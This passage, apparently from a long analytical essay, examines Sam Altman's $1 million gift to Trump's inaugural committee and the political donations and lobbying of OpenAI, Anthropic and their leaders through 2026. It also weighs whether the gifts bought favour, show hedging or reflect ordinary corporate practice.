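If a donation did help Stargate, Ellison's is a likelier candidate than Altman's. Ellison made the introduction that mattered, and his donation was about 45 times as large. He gave about $45 million to a nonprofit that backed Trump's 2024 campaign, according to people familiar with the fundraising whom the Journal interviewed. The nonprofit did not have to disclose the gift, and the public learned of it only in June 2026. *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45 million to a pro-Trump group* (Lake, 2026) describes the gift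 alongside Oracle's later successes, including Stargate and a share in TikTok's American business. The White House replied that Trump works with every American business. Lake does not show that the gift caused these successes, and Ellison's long acquaintance with Trump might have been enough without it.

Other donors' experience also counts against the idea that $1 million bought protection. In spring 2025 the government was still pursuing antitrust cases against Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, according to Public Citizen's *Trump’s Inauguration Donor Pool Includes $50 Million in Contributions from Corporations*, though the Justice Department did drop a demand that Google sell its AI businesses. In Axios' *Trump's tariffs could hit his big corporate donors* (2025), Michael Glassner, a former Trump adviser, said the donations themselves would not affect policy. He was about to open a lobbying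 firm, so he had some interest in saying that a donation alone was not enough.

But the gift may have mattered as part of a wider effort to win Trump over. Altman had called Trump a threat to America, and Musk was well placed to remind Trump of it. Giving $1 million in public was a cheap way for Altman to show that he no longer wanted a fight, and it may have made it easier for Ellison and others to vouch for him. The accounts of that effort neither confirm this nor rule it out.

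Altman may also have donated to avoid standing out. Public Citizen's *Corporations and Billionaires Funnel Millions Into Trump Inauguration Committee* lists gifts from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Apple's Tim Cook and the AI search company Perplexity. A donation brings little advantage when so many competitors give, but not donating might attract attention to a company, particularly if its chief executive is a former critic. Public Citizen thinks fear of retribution drove many of the gifts, and it names Altman among Trump's former adversaries. If that fear was Altman's motive, the gift succeeded if it prevented retribution, which would be very hard to detect.

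### Research on what donors receive

A good test would compare companies that gave to the inauguration with companies that had similar business before the government but didn't give. The available evidence doesn't meet that standard.

The closest evidence is a spring 2025 count by Public Citizen, which found 58 corporate donors facing at least 88 federal enforcement actions when Trump took office. Within about three months, the government had dropped cases against 11 of them and halted cases against six more, or 29% of the donors in total. It is impossible to tell whether that is high without the rate for companies that gave nothing. By January 2026, the government had cancelled or frozen actions against 166 corporations, including 31 that had given to the inauguration or to Trump's White House ballroom and 135 with no known gift to either.

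The size of each company's inaugural gift does not explain which cryptocurrency companies benefited. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, which gave $1 million, but it also dropped cases against Consensys, which gave $100,000, and Cumberland DRW, for which Public Citizen lists no inaugural gift. The administration had decided to go easier on the whole industry, and the industry's political spending may have influenced that decision.

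Academic studies have mostly looked at campaign donations or personal ties:

- Koch and Schiereck, in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, studied companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, after the 2024 election. They measured abnormal returns, meaning the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain. Within five days, companies whose chief executives leaned Republican in their donations had done 3.5 percentage points better than those whose chiefs leaned Democratic.
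- A study of Trump's first term found that large companies connected to him gained up to 3.7% in abnormal returns after the 2016 election. They were also up to 4% less likely to face new investigations, according to MSUToday.
- Megginson and Salas (2021) and two colleagues examined requests for exemption from Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods. Past contributions to the president's party raised a company's chance of approval, and contributions to the opposition lowered it.
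- Other researchers used close elections, where chance largely decides the winner, to compare companies whose candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost. They covered 18,744 races from 1980 to 2010 and nearly 150,000 contributions from corporate political committees. The study, which Kellogg Insight (2017) describes, looked at share prices after each election and found no evidence that companies benefited from backing the winner.

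The tariff study is the most relevant to Altman because it measures officials' decisions rather than investors' expectations, and it finds a penalty for backing the other side. Altman had given almost exclusively to Democrats for years. But the companies in the study contributed before anyone knew who would win, which shows loyalty in a way that a gift to the winner does not. The study therefore suggests that Altman's past donations could hurt him, but it offers little evidence that giving $1 million in December would make up for them.

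### Later decisions that OpenAI welcomed

Trump repealed Biden's order on AI safety as soon as he took office. Axios' *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* notes that he had already vowed to do so. Nothing ties the repeal to Altman's money. Trump also signed an order on his first day to speed up permits for energy projects. OpenAI had lobbied for faster permitting since at least the Las Vegas meeting, but energy companies had lobbied for it for much longer.

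In May 2025 the administration decided to loosen Biden's limits on chip exports. This made possible a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI would get the first gigawatt. The change also helped Nvidia, which sells the chips and had also given $1 million to the inauguration. By then Altman had much better access to Trump. In March he had dined with Trump at an event for people who had each given $1 million to the president's super PAC, although To Vima's July article does not say whether Altman had donated.

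Musk had spent more than $250 million on Trump's campaign. When he heard that Altman would stand beside Trump to announce the Abu Dhabi project, he complained to Trump's aides and to OpenAI's partner there. The White House agreed to delay the announcement by a week and keep American officials away from it, but the project went ahead.

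## What did the gift show about the politics of the leading AI companies?

Most of the leading AI companies, or people who ran them, gave to Trump's inauguration. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's close rival Anthropic, later told his staff that Anthropic had not donated to Trump.

### The AI companies on the donor list

The amended Form 13 from the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee lists these gifts from the industry:

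| Donor | Amount | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | $1,000,000 | 13 December 2024 |
| Perplexity | $1,000,000 | 13 December 2024 |
| Amazon | $1,000,000 | 23 December 2024 |
| Meta | $1,000,000 | 30 December 2024 |
| Google | $1,000,000 | 6 January 2025 |
| Anthropic | $50,000 | 8 January 2025 |
| Nvidia | $1,000,000 | 13 January 2025 |
| Microsoft | $750,000 | 13 and 28 January 2025 |
| X Corp. | $1,000,000 in advertising | 15 January 2025 |

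The form has no entry for OpenAI, Amodei, Musk or xAI. Musk's social media company, X Corp., gave advertising instead of cash. Oklo, a nuclear power company that Altman then chaired, gave $250,000 ten days after he did. A third of Microsoft's money arrived eight days after the inauguration, though the company may have promised it earlier.

Anthropic gave $50,000, a twentieth of Altman's donation. That amount matched the lowest of the committee's five benefit tiers, which included neither of the dinners. The committee does not list Anthropic among the donors it refunded, so it evidently kept the money.

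Anthropic gave company money to Trump's inaugural committee, while OpenAI as a company gave it nothing. This complicates the common contrast between an OpenAI that paid Trump and an Anthropic that did not. The contrast is more accurate for how much the companies' leaders gave, especially when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is included.

### Amodei's memo

Amodei drew the contrast himself in early 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon. The military wanted Anthropic to agree to "all lawful use" of its models, and the company refused. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration then cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and labelled it a national security risk. Within hours, OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected.

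In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei wrote that one of the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic was that "we haven't donated to Trump (while OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot)". The longer extract in The Daily Beast gives his other reasons: Anthropic had not offered Trump "dictator-style praise", as he said Altman had, and it had supported AI regulation, spoken openly about problems such as job losses, and kept to its limits on how its models could be used.

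Amodei's statement about donations is hard to reconcile with the filing. He criticized OpenAI over the $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave to a pro-Trump super PAC, as The Decoder explains. Amodei could argue that Anthropic's money went to an inaugural committee rather than to Trump or a campaign, but a super PAC is legally further from Trump than a committee he appoints. If Brockman's gift counts as a donation to Trump, so does Anthropic's. Amodei was right about the difference in scale, since Brockman's gift was 500 times as large, and he may have forgotten or never known about the $50,000.

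Amodei soon apologised for the memo's tone, saying he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). By then others had noted the contrast. Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*, for example, quoted the line about not donating and cited Brockman's and Altman's gifts in support.

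The memo also makes a claim about cause, which is harder to test. Amodei and Altman had both attacked Trump in the past. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reports that before the 2024 election Amodei called Trump a "feudal warlord" in a Facebook post he later deleted, endorsed Kamala Harris, and gave more than $214,000 to Democratic candidates and committees. Altman's record was fairly similar, so past hostility alone can't explain why the administration treated their companies differently. But after the election Altman praised Trump, while Anthropic kept arguing for regulation that Trump opposed.

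The immediate cause of the break was a disagreement over contract terms. A larger donation might have made officials more patient with Anthropic, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the Pentagon would have dropped its demand. During Trump's second term, the government had put Anthropic on its list of approved AI vendors even though the company's backers had given heavily to Democrats. That counts against the idea that donations decided how officials treated the company.

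### Brockman's much larger gifts

Brockman gave far more than Altman. He and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, after Trump had returned to office. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so the money, like an inaugural gift, could not help him win the presidency, though MAGA Inc. could spend it on his allies. A campaign to boycott ChatGPT followed. Amodei called the donation "evil" in conversation with colleagues, according to The Currency.

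Greg Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. The group said the couple would give the same amount in 2026, and told The New York Times in February that the money would arrive by the end of March. It had not arrived by the end of June. That month, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

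Brockman had described the Leading the Future donation as personal, as Altman's inaugural gift was. Many OpenAI employees disagreed, and some criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Ten days before Brockman's Slack message, OpenAI published a blog post saying that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". In July, some staff pledged a total of more than $200,000 to an opposing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, according to Stan.

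The Guardrails Alliance took credit for Brockman's reversal, which it attributed to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but Brockman's message, which mentioned the distraction for staff, supports at least part of the claim. He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He did not say he had changed his mind about regulation.

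The episode shows that employees, customers and rivals may not accept the legal distinction between an executive's political donations and his company's. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so objections from staff can hurt a company. Altman's gift was much smaller than Brockman's and went to a ceremonial fund, which may be why it caused less trouble inside OpenAI.

### Altman's giving after the inauguration

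Altman did not follow the $1 million donation with open financial support for the Republicans. In 2025 he held a fundraiser for Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. In June 2026 he said he would not donate in the midterms and that he wanted money out of politics.

That wish is consistent with his 2016 complaint that campaign finance laws were broken. It also suited OpenAI, which was distancing itself from Leading the Future at about the same time. By 2026 Altman had met Trump repeatedly and no longer needed a donation to show goodwill. These facts don't show that the statement was insincere, but they do suggest he gave up little by making it.

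### Anthropic's money

Anthropic later spent far more on politics than it gave to the inauguration. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and works with both parties, and it gave another $20 million in July. The total is 800 times its inaugural gift and 40 times Altman's.

Accounts differ on what the money was for. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first donation as a way to help congressional candidates and counter Leading the Future, which planned to spend $125 million that year. Anthropic (2026) says that both donations were only for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence any candidate's election. The restriction matters, but its effect is limited because an organisation that receives $40 million for one part of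 its work can more easily raise money for the other parts.

Anthropic's leaders and staff have also funded election campaigns directly. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and five other employees gave it a combined total of more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The company's restriction does not apply to these gifts.

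In April 2026 Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee (PAC). Unlike a super PAC, it can give directly to candidates, but it takes only voluntary donations from employees, who can each give up to $5,000 a year. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the PAC would give to both parties. It had contributed $198,250 to candidates by 1 December, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026).

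Anthropic's spending on lobbyists rose from $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The article attributes the increase to Trump's second term. But the first figure dates from about seven months before Trump was elected, and Anthropic was growing quickly, so some of the rise would probably have happened under any president.

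Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown has begun giving to Republicans. Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Brown had rarely given before, and not to Republicans. Shultz points out that the change coincided with Anthropic's attempts to improve relations with the administration, which he openly scorns. The timing does not establish why Brown gave, and he may simply be a Republican, as The Wall Street Journal called him.

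On 27 September 2026, Amodei had a late dinner with Trump, their first one-on-one meeting. Trump had spent weeks dismissing Amodei's calls to slow the development of AI, according to the Washington Post report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO*. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) also reports that Trump had rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted. Amodei got the kind of access that inaugural donors had paid for, even after months of public conflict and though the donor list showed only $50,000 from his company. By then Anthropic was important enough that Trump had reason to hear from its chief executive regardless of the donation. Trump had the same reason to hear from Altman, which makes it harder to credit Altman's access to his $1 million.

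### Changing sides, hedging or ordinary practice?

Some observers might see the gifts of December 2024 as the start of a move by the AI industry from the Democrats to the Republicans. The best evidence for this view is Brockman's money for MAGA Inc., which was far more than courtesy required and went to an openly partisan group. Brown's donations and Altman's break with the Democrats in July 2025 also support it.

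A lasting change of party should show up in whom people support when they are free to choose, and that evidence is mixed. Altman raised money for Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, within a year of giving to Trump. AnthroPAC set out to support both parties. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who had given more than $20 million to Democrats, joined Anthropic's board in May 2025.

The industry's election spending has divided mainly over regulation. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, a group that favours regulation spent millions to elect Alex Bores, who had campaigned on AI safety. Think Big, a group on the other side, spent millions to defeat him. The winner was Micah Lasher. A donor who had simply switched to the Republicans would have had little reason to care which Democrat won.

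Hedging fits Altman's record better. He gave to Biden's re-election effort in 2023, gave to Trump's inauguration in 2024, and helped a Democratic senator in 2025, which is roughly what one would expect from someone who wants to be on good terms with whoever governs. Hedging also fits Anthropic's mix of a small inaugural gift, more lobbying and a committee that gives to both parties.

Hedging does not explain everything the companies did. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's language and spent $40 million promoting rules that the president disliked, which a company that only wanted to stay on good terms with the government would not have done. It seems to have been willing to pay for access while accepting conflict over policy. Brockman's $50 million was also more than a hedge would need, and he gave half of it to Leading the Future because he cared about the policy, or because he thought OpenAI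 would benefit from it.

Taken alone, the inaugural gifts look most like ordinary corporate practice. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee also received $1 million each from McDonald's, Pfizer and Goldman Sachs, none of which had much to do with AI policy. GZERO Media reported that Perplexity's chief business officer said the company gave because it wanted to "be a good partner to the administration", a reason almost any company with business in Washington could have given. Some technology companies had also given to earlier inaugurations.

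Altman's gift was unusual because he gave as an individual and had once called Trump a threat to the country. The custom of giving to inaugurations explains why $1 million seemed a normal sum, but hedging is the more convincing explanation for why he wanted to be on the donor list at all. The list is therefore weak evidence of what AI executives believe. Their later gifts are better evidence, because the executives had to choose between groups that wanted different laws.

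The Democrats won the 2026 midterms and will take control of Congress in January 2027, which gives the AI industry a reason to hedge again. Leading the Future, an industry campaign group backed with $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had put $55.7 million into the elections by the beginning of October. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that the industry's groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. It also found that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so these results may owe more to the Democrats' wide victory than to either side's money. If hedging explains gifts like Altman's, AI executives can be expected to give more to Democrats now.

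### The worry about oversight

Senators Warren and Bennet suspected the inaugural donors of trying to buy favour from officials who were investigating them. The worry is greater with AI companies because the government has several kinds of power over them. It buys their models, grants permits for their data centres, controls exports of the chips they need and would enforce any safety rules. Officials unhappy with a company in one of these areas can punish it in another. A company that knows this may keep quiet about risks, or accept terms it thinks unsafe, without anyone asking it to.

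The Pentagon dispute gives some support to that worry. Anthropic refused a condition, lost its contracts and got a damaging label, and a competitor took the work the same day. Other labs could reasonably conclude that refusing would hurt their business. Fortune reported that employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic's legal fight, which suggests they saw a danger to themselves as well.

Government ownership would add another conflict of interest. Reports in July 2026 described a proposal for the federal government to take a 5% stake in OpenAI. A stake could give the public a share of the profits and officials a better view of the company. But the government would also lose money if a safety rule lowered OpenAI's value, and it would have a financial reason to favor OpenAI over its rivals.

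The opposing argument is that a lab has to work with whatever government voters elect. Officials cannot write sensible rules for systems they do not understand, and the companies that build those systems know the most about them. A lab that refuses to deal with a president gives up influence to competitors who may care less about safety. Altman made a similar argument during the Pentagon dispute, when he said it is "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

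This is a good reason to meet officials, share research and compete for contracts, but a weaker reason to give them money. Amodei's dinner shows that a lab can get a hearing without a seven-figure inaugural gift, although it took him until the second year of Trump's term. Respect for an elected government also does not oblige a company to sell on any terms the government sets. Anthropic's refusal was the kind of commercial and ethical choice that suppliers are normally free to make.

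Anthropic's spending also raises a concern about oversight. The company funds the promotion of rules that would bind its rivals as well as itself, and its employees help elect the people who would write them. Those rules may well be good, but a legislator who depends on one AI company's money to resist another's is still relying on the industry to decide how it should be regulated.
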